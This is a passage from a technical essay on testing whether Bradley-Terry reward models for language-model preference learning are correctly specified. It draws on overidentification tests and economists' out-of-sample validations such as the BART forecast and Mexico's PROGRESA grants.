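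*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that $n$ responses have $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise choice probabilities but only $n-1$ free scores. The model therefore places six testable restrictions on five responses, one on three, and none on two. Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt. Some score gap then exactly fits whatever share of judges prefers the first response, so the model can fail only because the network has to use the same features and weights for every prompt.

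Preferences can fail this test and still be orderly. A 70% win rate for A over C satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A's win rate over C to be at least the larger of the two rates along the chain. If C beat A more than half the time, the preferences would form a cycle that no scores could reproduce. Rawat notes that Bradley-Terry is strictly more demanding than GARP, the condition economists use to check whether someone's purchases could come from maximising any utility function.

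We may learn little about judges when preference data pass a test of the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the model fits exactly whenever the winners come from one distribution and the losers, independently, from another. Developers can create such data by labelling a strong model's responses as winners and a weak model's as losers. The log-odds then add up perfectly, but a response's score is only the log of how many times likelier the strong model is to produce it than the weak one.

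### Looking for misfit in real data

When judges have compared the same pairs many times, a developer can check whether the reward model predicts new judgments better than the raw win rates do. In our example, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A a 64% chance against B, B a 64% chance against C, and A a 76% chance against C. Its average log loss on new judgments would be 0.619, compared with 0.611 for the true rates. Pairwise accuracy is 70% for both because both rank the responses A, B, C, so accuracy can't reveal the misfit, and log loss barely does. Raw win rates are also noisy. With fewer than about 20 judgments per pair, the Bradley-Terry model would usually predict better than the raw win rates, even though it is wrong.

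When there are no repeated judgments, a developer could train a second network that reads both responses together and outputs a preference probability without scoring each response separately. If this network predicts held-out choices clearly better than a reward model of similar size, a single score per response probably fails to capture some of what determines the choices.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines Bradley-Terry scores as those whose differences come closest, in squared error, to the log-odds of the preferences. This definition makes the loss easy to see. In the example, all three log-odds are 0.85, but the closest score differences are 0.56, 0.56 and 1.13. No adjustment of the scores can remove the remaining 0.28 on each step round the loop from A to B to C and back to A.

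Evidence that cycles occur comes partly from language models that act as judges. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) cites earlier findings of substantial intransitivity in such judgments. On one benchmark, AlpacaEval, the ranking of systems depended on which system served as the baseline. Judges also declared A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. Huang, Sun and Yang rephrase each prompt several ways, draw a graph of which system beat which for each version, and discard the graphs with too many cycles before fitting scores. This may well produce steadier leaderboards, but it would ruin a specification test because it discards the evidence against the model.

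Many experiments have studied how people choose among three options. Adding a clearly inferior decoy, for example, can make the option it resembles more popular. Seshadri and Ugander warn that such context effects often conflict in direction and size, so their combined effect in a larger problem is hard to predict. These context effects matter most when judges see several responses at once. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and the developers turned each ranking into pairs. Pairs taken from a single ranking can never form a cycle, so they can't be used to test whether that judge's preferences are cyclic.

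Random error produces cycles even when Bradley-Terry is true, so counting them is not enough to test the model. If the true win rates are 70%, 70% and 84.5% and judges compare each pair once, 15% of such triples will form a cycle. But the model also implies that the cycle A over B over C over A is as likely as its reverse, whatever the scores, because the score gaps sum to zero around the loop. If A, B and C always come from the same three systems, a developer can count the two kinds of cycle over many prompts without estimating any scores. If the win rates of A over B, B over C and A over C are all 70%, 1,000 prompts would give about 147 cycles in one direction and 63 in the other, a difference of almost six standard errors. This test works only if errors are independent between comparisons and departures from the model mostly point the same way from prompt to prompt.

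### What a misspecified fit recovers

Pukdee and colleagues show that, with enough data, fitting finds the scores whose implied preferences are closest to the real ones, as measured by average Kullback-Leibler divergence with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. These weights affect the scores if Bradley-Terry is wrong, but not if it is right. In the example, the fit puts A 1.15 above C when all pairs are equally common, but only 0.89 above C when comparisons of A with C are ten times as common as the others. Two developers who ask the same judges about the same responses could therefore get different rewards if they use the pairs in different proportions. This suggests a Hausman test, in which a developer changes the weights, refits and checks whether the scores move by more than sampling error.

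Sometimes only the link function, the curve that turns a score gap into a probability, is wrong. If judges click at random one time in ten, even a perfect response beats a terrible one only 95% of the time, and the logistic curve converts that to a score gap of 2.9, however large the real difference. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) follows an approach from econometrics and treats the curve as unknown. One of his methods finds the increasing curve that best fits the comparisons for each candidate policy, then chooses the policy with the highest likelihood. Other methods estimate the curve by regression or use only the order of the score gaps. He tested them on synthetic data and on a Qwen3 language model, as a proof of concept.

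Comparisons among three responses also help here. If the data contain only isolated pairs, a flexible curve could stretch large reward gaps and shrink small ones without changing the fit. Each triple adds the constraint that the gap between A and C equals the gaps between A and B and between B and C combined. With enough triples, the gaps can only be rescaled uniformly. However, a flexible curve makes the model harder to reject. In our example, some increasing curve would fit any win rate for A over C above 70%. This approach also assumes that everyone's preferences vary around one common reward, so it can't accommodate cycles or groups of judges who want different things.

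### Judges who want different things

Our example can arise even when every judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose 70% of judges always rank A over B over C, and 30% always rank them in reverse, so every pair splits 70 to 30. The test correctly rejects a single Bradley-Terry reward, but the mistake was to pool the two groups. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove more generally that a mixture of Bradley-Terry judges is not itself Bradley-Terry. Counting cycles can help show whether a rejection comes from disagreement between judges or from individual judges who don't follow Bradley-Terry. If every judge follows Bradley-Terry and one judge makes all three comparisons for a prompt, the cycle A over B over C over A is as likely as its reverse, however much judges disagree. Disagreement can upset this balance if a different judge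 makes each comparison.

A sufficiently flexible reward fitted to pooled data ranks responses by Borda count, the average share of judges who prefer a response to the alternatives in the dataset. The ranking therefore depends on those alternatives. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, half the judges give three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has a higher average reward than the first, 5 against 4.5. The pooled fit also ranks the second above the first when the third makes up 2% of the alternatives, but reverses them when its share rises to 4%, even with unlimited data. In another example, a third of judges love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but win 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others, so the pooled fit ranks them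 first.

Pooling also reduces the influence of judges with strong views. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) consider a case where 70% of judges gain one unit of utility from a response, relative to an alternative, and 30% lose a large amount $M$. With $M=3$, the average utility is −0.2, yet 53% of choices favour the response, so it gets a positive score. However large $M$ becomes, the share never falls below 51%, because the 30% can do no more than reject the response every time.

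Their remedy, the sign estimator, replaces the usual log-likelihood with a count of the comparisons in which the reward ranks the pair as the judge did. If individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility, so the method recovers the right ranking. On simulated judges modelled on real people, it cut the angle between the estimated and true preference weights from 63° to 41°, and disagreement with the population's preferences from 12% to 8%. But it would get the ranking wrong in their 70/30 example too, because the utilities there are not spread symmetrically and the estimator follows the majority, which favours the response.

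It is also unclear how much weight to give strong views, since a judge who answers consistently may care more than others or may just be more careful. In any case, Shirali and colleagues show that anonymous comparisons can't identify the average reward across groups. Pairing each comparison with another by the same judge is enough for a partial correction.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward model can contradict even a unanimous preference when its rewards are weighted sums of fixed features. Their construction is close to our example. Let response A have detail 2 and warmth 1, B have detail 1 and warmth 1, and C have neither. The 70% group values detail and warmth equally, while the 30% group dislikes detail and doesn't care about warmth. A and B differ only in detail, B and C differ in both detail and warmth, and both pairs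 split 70 to 30. The fit therefore gives detail a weight of 0.58 and warmth a weight of zero.

A variant of C has slightly less detail (−0.01) and slightly more warmth (0.02). Both groups prefer it to C, but the reward model scores it lower. Adding the judges' comparisons of the variant to the data does not correct this. Ge and colleagues include a near-copy of every response in the data, and when the differences between the copies and the originals are small enough, the weights hardly change.

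A reward that could score every response freely would not make this error, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width still can. Their results leave open how often developers encounter datasets that cause it. Hollender and Kraiczy note that unanimity becomes rare with many judges, and they apply the idea to a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each treated as a voter. They also find that, under further assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the differences are of equal size. Ge and colleagues had instead replaced the standard fit with a voting rule, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that violates unanimity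 and majority agreement less often than the standard linear fit. Any developer with several judgments per pair can check for the problem by looking for pairs on which all judges agree but the reward model differs.

### Outcomes or decisions

A choice model also contains an assumption about what people are judging. Early work on learning from comparisons showed people short clips of an agent's behaviour and assumed that they preferred the clip with the higher total reward. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first car has not hit anything yet, so its total reward is higher, but most people would prefer the second clip.

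Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people compare clips by regret, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. They taught people a delivery game with rewards expressed in dollars, then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. On held-out preferences, the regret model had a log loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the choice a person actually made a typical probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, so both models left a good deal unexplained.

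They also ran, in effect, a specification test. The older model implies that among pairs with the same difference in total reward, nothing else should affect preferences. In the two groups of pairs large enough to test, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. When data were scarce, rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, though both models produced it with enough preferences. The study used one simple game and excluded people who seemed not to understand it.

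A sequel, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examined what happens when people judge by regret but researchers interpret the result as reward. Another, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), examined whether people can be influenced to judge as the model assumes. If they can, a good fit partly reflects how the judges were trained. Total reward and regret make the same predictions for two complete answers to the same prompt, so the choice between them matters mainly for agents whose work people judge before it is finished.

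### Too few judgments and too many

Seshadri and Ugander prove that testing IIA can require very large samples. In the worst case, the number of observed choices any test needs grows at least with the square root of the combined size of all the choice sets being tested. Going from 20 options to 40 raises this bound about 1,450-fold if violations might occur in any subset of the options, but only roughly doubles it if the test is limited to pairs. Pairwise comparisons are therefore relatively easy to test, although the proof does not provide a test that reaches the bound. Even with pairs, we can conclude little from a small sample. In our example, the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors with 40 comparisons per pair instead of 400.

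With very large samples, a test can reject a choice model over a trivial misfit, since no choice model is exactly right. If A beat C 83.5% of the time instead of the predicted 84.5%, about 60,000 comparisons per pair would put the gap at 4.5 standard errors, as before, though hardly anyone would care about the difference. A developer should therefore check how much the misfit would change the trained policy. In the original example, suppose the starting model gives A and C equally often and $\tau=1$. Training on the fitted reward would make it give A 76% of the time, compared with 70% under a reward fitted only to the direct comparisons of A and C.

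In practice, judges see most pairs of responses only once, so there are no win rates to add up and any test has to pool different prompts. One candidate is White's information matrix test, which compares two estimates of the precision of a model's parameters that should agree if the model is correct. *Information matrix tests for multinomial logit models* notes that Andrew Chesher reinterpreted it in 1984 as a test for unobserved differences between people. For a comparison with predicted probability $p$ and outcome $y$ (1 if the judge prefers the first response, 0 if not), the two estimates differ in proportion to $(1-2p)(y-p)$. The test can therefore detect systematic errors where $p is far from 1/2$, even if no pair appears twice. However, a large network may adjust its scores enough to hide much of the misfit.

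Collecting a small dataset for the purpose would be more informative. A developer could take 2,000 prompts, generate a response to each from the same three systems, and buy 6,000 judgments, one for each pair of responses. One judge would make all three comparisons for half of the prompts, and three different judges would make one each for the rest.

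## Do different ways of asking people point to the same reward?

The tests in the last section all relied on asking people which of two responses is better. But people also express preferences when they rate responses on a scale, say in surveys what matters to them, ask for a shorter response, or edit a draft before sending it. If the same preferences underlie all of these, each should lead to roughly the same reward. Economists check for such agreement with an overidentification test.

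### Why spare evidence allows a test

An overidentification test starts from moment conditions. A moment condition states that some average would be exactly zero in the whole population if the model were right and its parameters had their true values. Let $d$ be the reward gap between two responses, and let $y$ be 1 if a judge prefers the first response and 0 if not. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

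$$\mathbb{E}\big[y-\sigma(d)\big]=0.$$

In the South Africa example, $d=1.39$ makes the sample average of $y-\sigma(d)$ exactly zero. If the judges had split differently, a different $d$ would have made it zero, so a single pair can't contradict the model.

Now suppose other people rate the two answers out of 100, and we somehow know that one unit of reward is worth ten rating points. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the ratings, then

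$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_1-R_2)/10-d\big]=0.$$

If the longer answer gets six points more on average, this condition implies a gap of 0.6, and no single $d$ satisfies both conditions in the sample. We would expect some discrepancy from sampling error even if the model were right, so we need to know how large a discrepancy sampling error could plausibly produce.

The econometrician Denis Sargan proposed a test for this in 1958, and Lars Peter Hansen generalised it in 1982. Write $\bar g(\theta)$ for the list of sample averages at parameter values $\theta$, and $V$ for their estimated covariance matrix. The Sargan-Hansen statistic is

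$$J=\min_\theta\; \bar g(\theta)^\top V^{-1}\,\bar g(\theta).$$

The analyst picks the parameters that bring all the averages as close to zero as possible, giving more weight to the more precise averages, and $J$ measures how far from zero they remain. If all the conditions hold and the sample is large, $J$ follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of spare conditions (conditions minus parameters). If there are no spare conditions, $J$ is zero whatever the data.

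In economics, the extra evidence may come from a randomised experiment. Todd and Wolpin point out that the variation created by a treatment can help to estimate a model's parameters, and that sometimes they can't be estimated without it. In those cases, the experiment is needed for estimation, so it can't also be used to test the model in this way.

### Three methods and one gap

In an invented example, a developer estimates the same reward gap from choices, ratings and edits. The three estimates are independent and on a common scale, and each has a standard error of 0.15. In this simple case, $J$ is the sum of the estimates' squared distances from their average, each divided by $0.15^2$.

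| Method | Estimated gap | Distance from average | Contribution to J | Gap with 0.5 added | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 0.80 | +0.23 | 2.4 | 1.30 | +0.23 |
| Ratings | 0.70 | +0.13 | 0.8 | 1.20 | +0.13 |
| Edits | 0.20 | −0.37 | 6.0 | 0.70 | −0.37 |

The contributions add up to a $J$ of about 9.2. There are three estimates and one unknown gap, so $J$ has two degrees of freedom. If the methods agreed, $J$ would exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time and 9.2 about 1% of the time, so we reject the hypothesis that they agree.

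The last two columns show what happens if all three methods overstate the gap by 0.5. This could happen if the better-looking response contains an invented detail that hardly anyone can check, and people give it credit however the developer asks them. The average rises from 0.57 to 1.07, but each method's distance from the average stays the same, and so does $J$. An error that all the methods share equally changes the estimated gap but not $J$. Three methods could even agree perfectly on a gap of 1.07, making $J$ zero, when the true gap is 0.57.

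The result also depends on estimating the size and correlation of the errors correctly. If the standard errors were 0.30, the same three estimates would give an unremarkable $J$ of 2.3. If the same people had used all three methods, their errors would probably be correlated, and a careless person's mistakes would partly cancel when we compared the methods. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of estimates, $J$ would double to 18.4.

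### Putting the answers on one scale

The example made the strong assumption that choices and edits share a common scale. Estimated gaps depend on how noisy the judgments are, as with the panel of experts earlier. If edits were four times as noisy as choices, a gap of 0.80 in choices would show up as 0.20 in edits, so the two estimates would imply the same underlying gap.

We could estimate a separate unit for each method, but that leaves fewer conditions to test. With three methods and two responses, there would be three estimates and three unknowns (the gap and the units of two methods relative to the third), which leaves nothing to test. In general, $M$ methods applied to $n$ responses leave $(M-1)(n-2)$ conditions to test, so a test needs at least three responses. The test checks whether the methods agree on the ratios between gaps. Suppose choices put A 0.80 above B and B 0.40 above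 C. If edits imply gaps of 0.20 and 0.10, they fit the same reward in a different unit. Gaps of 0.20 and −0.10 would not fit, because no positive scale factor turns 0.40 into −0.10.

Individual people also use the same rating scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which compares ratings with pairwise judgments of aesthetic quality, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Subtracting one of a person's ratings from another removes the effect of how generous they are, but not of how much they favor extreme scores. Dividing the difference by the spread of that person's scores removes both effects, but assumes that everyone saw responses that varied equally in quality.

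Response times have the same problem. People tend to answer faster when their preference is strong, but some people answer every question quickly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore ranks comparisons by speed only within groups, such as one annotator's answers, and trains the reward model to reproduce these rankings along with the choices. On simulated data, this method needed 61% to 83% as much data as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to perform equally well. It assumes only that faster answers mean stronger preferences within a group, which is a much weaker assumption than a common scale across groups.

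The other sources need more translation. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes feedback on a particular piece of behaviour from descriptive feedback on its features. An edit concerns one response, while a stated priority or a request for shorter answers concerns a feature and implies something about two particular responses only if we can measure how much of that feature each one has.

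Requests and edits also tend to reveal only the direction of a preference or its minimum strength, not its exact size. Someone who asks for a shorter answer doesn't tell us how much better it would be. Someone who rewrites a paragraph presumably values the improvement more than the trouble of making it, while someone who leaves it alone may like it or may be busy. We can turn requests and edits into inequalities about the reward, but inequalities are easier to satisfy than equations, so they are a weaker test.

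Finally, the methods should be tested on the same responses, with either the same people or random groups from one population. Otherwise, differences between the groups could be mistaken for differences between the methods.

### Ratings against comparisons

The best-known comparison of two methods is *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), which used 500 pairs of responses written by Alpaca-7B, an early open language model. Some crowdworkers rated each response on its own from 1 to 7, while others saw both together and either chose one or called them equal. Bansal and colleagues combined three workers' answers for each item and found that the ratings and the comparisons led to different verdicts for 59.4% of pairs. When the language model GPT-3.5 answered both kinds of question for 42,000 pairs, its ratings and comparisons conflicted for 58% of them.

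Most of the disagreement involves ties, so it is less serious than these figures suggest. In 45% of the human pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. One response got the higher rating and the other won the comparison in only 14.2% of pairs. Still, the agreement isn't good. Among pairs with a winner under both methods, about a third switched winners. If the two sets of answers had been unrelated, with the same shares of ties and wins, they would have matched on 33% of pairs, not far below the actual 40.6%.

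Some of this disagreement must be noise, since people disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. They made the same choice 74% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If a person picks the response they really prefer 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, their two answers will match 68% of the time ($0.8^2+0.2^2$). Two methods could therefore measure the same reward without bias and still disagree on about a third of pairs.

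Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth worker's choices with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time. So changing the question seems to have caused about as much disagreement as asking a different person the same question. The 62.7% baseline makes the methods' agreement look slightly better than it is, because three people's combined answers are less noisy than one person's and should agree more often. The question may therefore still have a real effect, but probably a much smaller one than we would infer from the 59.4% figure.

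The ratings and comparisons also came from different people, with 13 workers doing all the ratings and 13 others all the comparisons. Bansal and colleagues tried a third method, in which workers rated two responses shown together. Its verdicts differed from those of the separate ratings for 58% of pairs. The researchers take this as a sign that people attend to different qualities when they see responses side by side, but ordinary noise could produce a similar figure.

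A match rate doesn't distinguish noise from real disagreement. The J test does, by comparing the size of the disagreement with the sampling error. With only a handful of judgments per response, the test would have little chance of detecting real disagreement on a single pair of responses. A developer would do better to use ratings and comparisons from many prompts, fit a model with the same features to each, and test whether the two models give similar weights to features such as length and accuracy.

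### What people say and what they reward

PRISM, the dataset behind the South Africa example, records the same people's preferences in several ways. Participants first used sliders from 0 to 100 to show how important it was to them that an AI system be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then held about six conversations each. Up to four language models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Afterwards, participants gave reasons for their choice and wrote feedback in their own words. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared these sources for 1,396 participants and 29,347 rated answers from 21 models.

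They first examined which features of an answer went with higher ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, and adjusting for which model wrote each one, an answer one standard deviation longer was rated 5.6 points higher. The same increase in relevance to the prompt added 3.7 points and in lists and headings added 1.9, while refusals and disclaimers lowered the rating by 2.1. The sliders had covered relevance, but not length, formatting or refusals.

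Chen and colleagues then checked whether people who gave an attribute higher priority also rewarded it more, and the result depended on how they measured the attribute. They first used simple measures computed from the text, such as the count of numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative". When a person's priority for an attribute was one standard deviation higher, the weight on its text measure was only 0.09 points higher on average (standard error 0.08). They also measured each attribute by what other participants thought of the model that had written the answer. When they included both measures in one analysis, the average effect of priority on the weight was 0.85 for other participants' opinions (standard error 0.23) and 0.00 for the text measures.

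Much of the apparent mismatch between what people say they want and what they reward probably came from the text measures. The count of numbers and capitalised words in an answer hardly predicted how factual participants found it, whereas the answer's length did. Someone who asks for informative answers and then rewards long ones may be consistent, but misled about which answers are informative.

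The better result also has weaknesses. Opinions of the 21 models are averaged over many people, so they are less noisy than a measure of one answer, and a model that scored well on one attribute usually scored well on the others (the average correlation was 0.92). However, the effect disappeared when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with opinions about the wrong attribute, so it can't come only from a general liking for good models.

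Participants' written requests were related to the weight they gave length in their ratings, but their relative priorities on the sliders had no detectable relation to it. Those who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. A difference of one standard deviation in these requests shifted the weight by 0.78 points, about a seventh of its average. The relation also held when only requests from earlier conversations were counted, so people were not simply explaining ratings they had just given. The rules that Chen and colleagues used to find requests caught only about a fifth of them, by their own estimate, and produced some false positives. These errors may have distorted the size of the effect.

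These checks are weaker than a J test. They show whether two sources vary together, but not whether they imply the same reward, because PRISM doesn't establish how many rating points equal one slider point. They also work only for averages over many people. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's feature weights from two halves of that person's conversations, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of about 0.02. Their simulations showed that such a low correlation is expected with so few conversations, even though people do differ in stable ways. For the same reason, personal information barely helped predict which answers someone would rate higher. The most useful kind raised pairwise accuracy by 0.13 percentage points from 65.8%, while a better model of the average participant raised it by 1.11 points.

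Economists have found a starker conflict between surveys and choices with money at stake. In *Estimating Coherency between Survey Data and Incentivized Experimental Data*, Belzil, Pernaudet and Poinas (2021) used two sources of data on how much Canadian high-school students valued financial aid. The students first answered a survey about their plans and the costs and benefits they expected from further study. At least a week later, they made 12 choices between up to $700 in cash now and a grant or loan of $500 to $4,000 if they went on to study. They knew they would receive the outcome of one randomly selected decision from the session.

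Belzil and colleagues used the survey to estimate how much each student valued higher education, and calculated from this what the aid should be worth to them. They also estimated the value of the aid directly from the students' choices in the experiment. The two sets of values were on different scales, because one referred to consumption over twenty years and the other to cash in hand, so they compared ranks, checking whether students who valued aid more than others in the survey also did so in the experiment. The correlations were about 0.3 for grants and 0.4 for loans.

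Belzil and colleagues then examined which students valued aid most, using the ranks of 13 characteristics such as ability and the expected financial return from university. If the survey and the experiment agreed, each characteristic should have the same weight in both. They rejected this for all 13 characteristics for grants and for 11 of them for loans. Five of the weights had opposite signs. Students who expected a high financial return from university would gain more than others from additional aid according to the survey, but less according to the experiment. A government deciding whom to help would reach opposite conclusions from the two sources, even though the same students provided both.

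Noise alone can produce low correlations. If random error makes up half the variance of each of two measures, a true correlation of 0.8 will show up as 0.4. Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Elicitation Methods*, compared several ways of measuring attitudes to risk in 4,282 Dutch people and found that the methods agreed better after correcting for measurement error. Belzil and colleagues argue that noise can't explain their result, because the students' characteristics account for about 60% of the variation in who ranked higher in the experiment than in the survey. But that figure is partly built in, because they computed both sets of values from those characteristics. The opposite signs are more convincing evidence of a real conflict.

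### What a rejection means

A high $J$ shows that the methods don't all fit one reward, but not which of them is wrong. In the invented example, $J$ falls to 0.2, with one degree of freedom, when edits are left out, but is 8.0 without ratings and 5.6 without choices. This shows that edits disagree with the other two methods, but edits could still be right, because choices and ratings may share a mistake that edits avoid. People often skim when they choose or rate, and may notice a made-up detail only when the text will carry their own name.

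Methods that estimate reliability from agreement run into the same difficulty. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the true preferences and each annotator's error rates together. It gives a high reliability score to annotators who usually match the estimated preferences, which come from the annotators' own answers. This is reasonable when people make independent mistakes, but when most of them make the same mistake, an annotator who avoids it gets a low score.

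Belzil and colleagues lean towards trusting the experiment because a thoughtless answer there could cost a student hundreds of dollars. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the test itself. The conflict could also come from their model, which had to turn vague answers about costs and benefits into a dollar value for aid. Or students may have taken the cash intending to save it for their studies, although Belzil and colleagues found just as much conflict when they left out the choices with the largest cash payments.

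Reward models fitted to different types of feedback can differ in accuracy even when all the feedback comes from one known reward. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated all the feedback for ten control tasks, such as making a virtual robot run. They used six types of feedback, which were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of typical situations, and comparisons between such descriptions, and fitted a separate reward model to each. In the tasks with virtual robots that run or swim, most of these models correlated highly with the true reward, but those based on demonstrations and corrections correlated much less.

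Those two types of feedback show what an expert would do, so Metz and colleagues had to decide what the expert's behaviour was better than. For demonstrations, they assumed it was better than random behaviour. An overidentification test might well reject agreement between the six models, even though there was only one reward, because the assumed link between the feedback and the reward was wrong.

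The models that stood out were not always worse for training either. A virtual humanoid trained on demonstrations performed almost as well as the expert, although the learned reward correlated poorly with the true one. In another task, rewards that correlated well with the true one led to disappointing performance. This may be partly because different-looking rewards can imply the same behaviour, as in the engine example. Averaging all six models matched the best single type in one task but did no better than the typical one in another, so pooling the sources does not reliably settle disagreements.

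To find out which method is at fault, a developer needs cases where the answer is known. They could plant pairs in which one response contains a plausible falsehood and see whether choices, ratings or edits favour it. This would also expose a bias that all three methods share, which $J$ can't detect. But it only works for qualities that someone can verify, and the developer has to think of them in advance.

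The methods may also disagree without any of them being at fault, because different questions can rightly get different answers. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, workers who compared two responses preferred the dense one to the other, which they found dull. Workers who rated the dense response on its own marked it down heavily for being dense and not following the instructions. Both reactions are understandable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) similarly attributes about a third of the inconsistent repeat ratings it examined in PRISM to cases where several legitimate ways of judging could conflict.

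This reply has some merit, but a developer could use it to explain away any rejection. Letting edits measure something slightly different from choices and ratings lowers $J$ to 0.2 in the invented example, but if every method can measure something different, there is nothing left to test. The reply is more credible if the developer can draw a testable prediction from it. Suppose the developer believes that edits give a smaller gap because people read more closely when they edit. Then asking judges to check each response line by line before choosing should move the gap in choices from 0.80 towards 0.20. If the gap stays at 0.80, the developer needs another explanation.

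Even if every answer is legitimate, the developer still has to choose which question to train on, and this choice affects which system looks best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's comparisons and another on its ratings, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the picked responses with a reference model's, the comparison-based model raised the win rate from 33.9% to 45.1%, and the rating-based model raised it to 39.2%. When people rated the responses separately, the rating-based model did slightly better, with a gain of 5 percentage points against 4.3. Developers usually train on comparisons, but most users of an assistant see one answer at a time, as the raters did.

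## How well have economists' models predicted experiments they were not fitted to?

Comparing choices, ratings and edits with each other can't reveal an error they all share, but predicting what people will do under new conditions and then observing them sometimes can. Economists have tested models of choice this way since the 1970s, with some impressive successes and some clear failures.

### A railway, a rent subsidy and a retirement bonus

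In the early 1970s, McFadden set out to forecast how many commuters would use the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a railway San Francisco was building. His team surveyed commuters before it opened. A random utility model fitted to their choices between cars and buses could predict how many would switch to a train with given fares and travel times. The team interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running, as he recalled in ACCESS Magazine (2002).

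| Journey to work | Predicted share | Actual share | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. BART also overestimated its total ridership, forecasting 258,500 for 1975 against an actual 131,400, according to a comment in ACCESS Magazine. McFadden's near-perfect prediction for BART involved some luck, since his predictions for the other three modes were off by an average of 2.7 percentage points. But an error of that size for BART would still have been much smaller than the official forecast's error.

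His larger errors are what we would expect if IIA fails, as in the red and blue bus example. A railway competes more closely with buses than with cars, so a logit model would predict too many bus riders and too few people driving alone, as this forecast did. Other changes between the surveys may also have contributed.

In 1985 David Wise tested a model of housing demand against a randomised experiment that offered a rent subsidy to some low-income families and nothing to the rest. He estimated the model from the unsubsidised families alone, used it to predict the effect of the subsidy, and compared the prediction with the measured effect. In their survey, Todd and Wolpin say they know of no earlier test of this kind, and of no later one until their own study of Mexico some two decades afterwards.

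Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and Wise used a sudden change in pension rules instead. They studied a firm whose pension plan encouraged staff to stay until 55 and leave before 65. In 1982 the firm offered a bonus to workers over 55 who retired. They fitted several models to departures before 1982 and compared the forecasts with how workers responded to the bonus. One was a structural model, in which workers weigh the future value of staying, and another was a probit, a standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes. *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003) reports that the structural model predicted the response better than the probit.

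Structural models don't always predict better than purely statistical ones. Michael Keane and Wolpin modelled the occupations of young American men up to age 26 and forecast them for later ages. Their model did better than a statistical one for white-collar jobs and worse for blue-collar jobs. Occupations change steadily with age, so such forecasts don't separate good models from bad ones very sharply.

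### Predicting the effect of Mexico's school grants

In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that pays poor rural families whose children attend school. The monthly grant rose from 70 pesos in third grade to 225 for boys and 255 for girls in ninth grade. With smaller payments for health and nutrition, the grants came to about a quarter of family income. To measure the effects, the government randomly selected 320 villages to start in 1998 and made 186 others wait.

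Todd and Wolpin wanted to predict the effect of the grants without using data on any family that had received one. School had no direct cost, so they had no price differences to learn from. But a child at school gives up wages, which varied, so Todd and Wolpin could use those differences instead.

Suppose a family has an income of 12,000 pesos a year and a child who could earn 6,000. With a grant of 2,000, it would have 14,000 pesos if the child went to school and 18,000 if the child worked. A family with an income of 14,000 and a child who could earn 4,000 faces the same two amounts without any grant. If the two families have similar tastes, the second family's choice shows what the first would do with the grant. In general, let $y$ be the family's other income, $w$ the child's wage, $s$ the grant and $h$ the share of the child's time spent at school. The family's consumption is then

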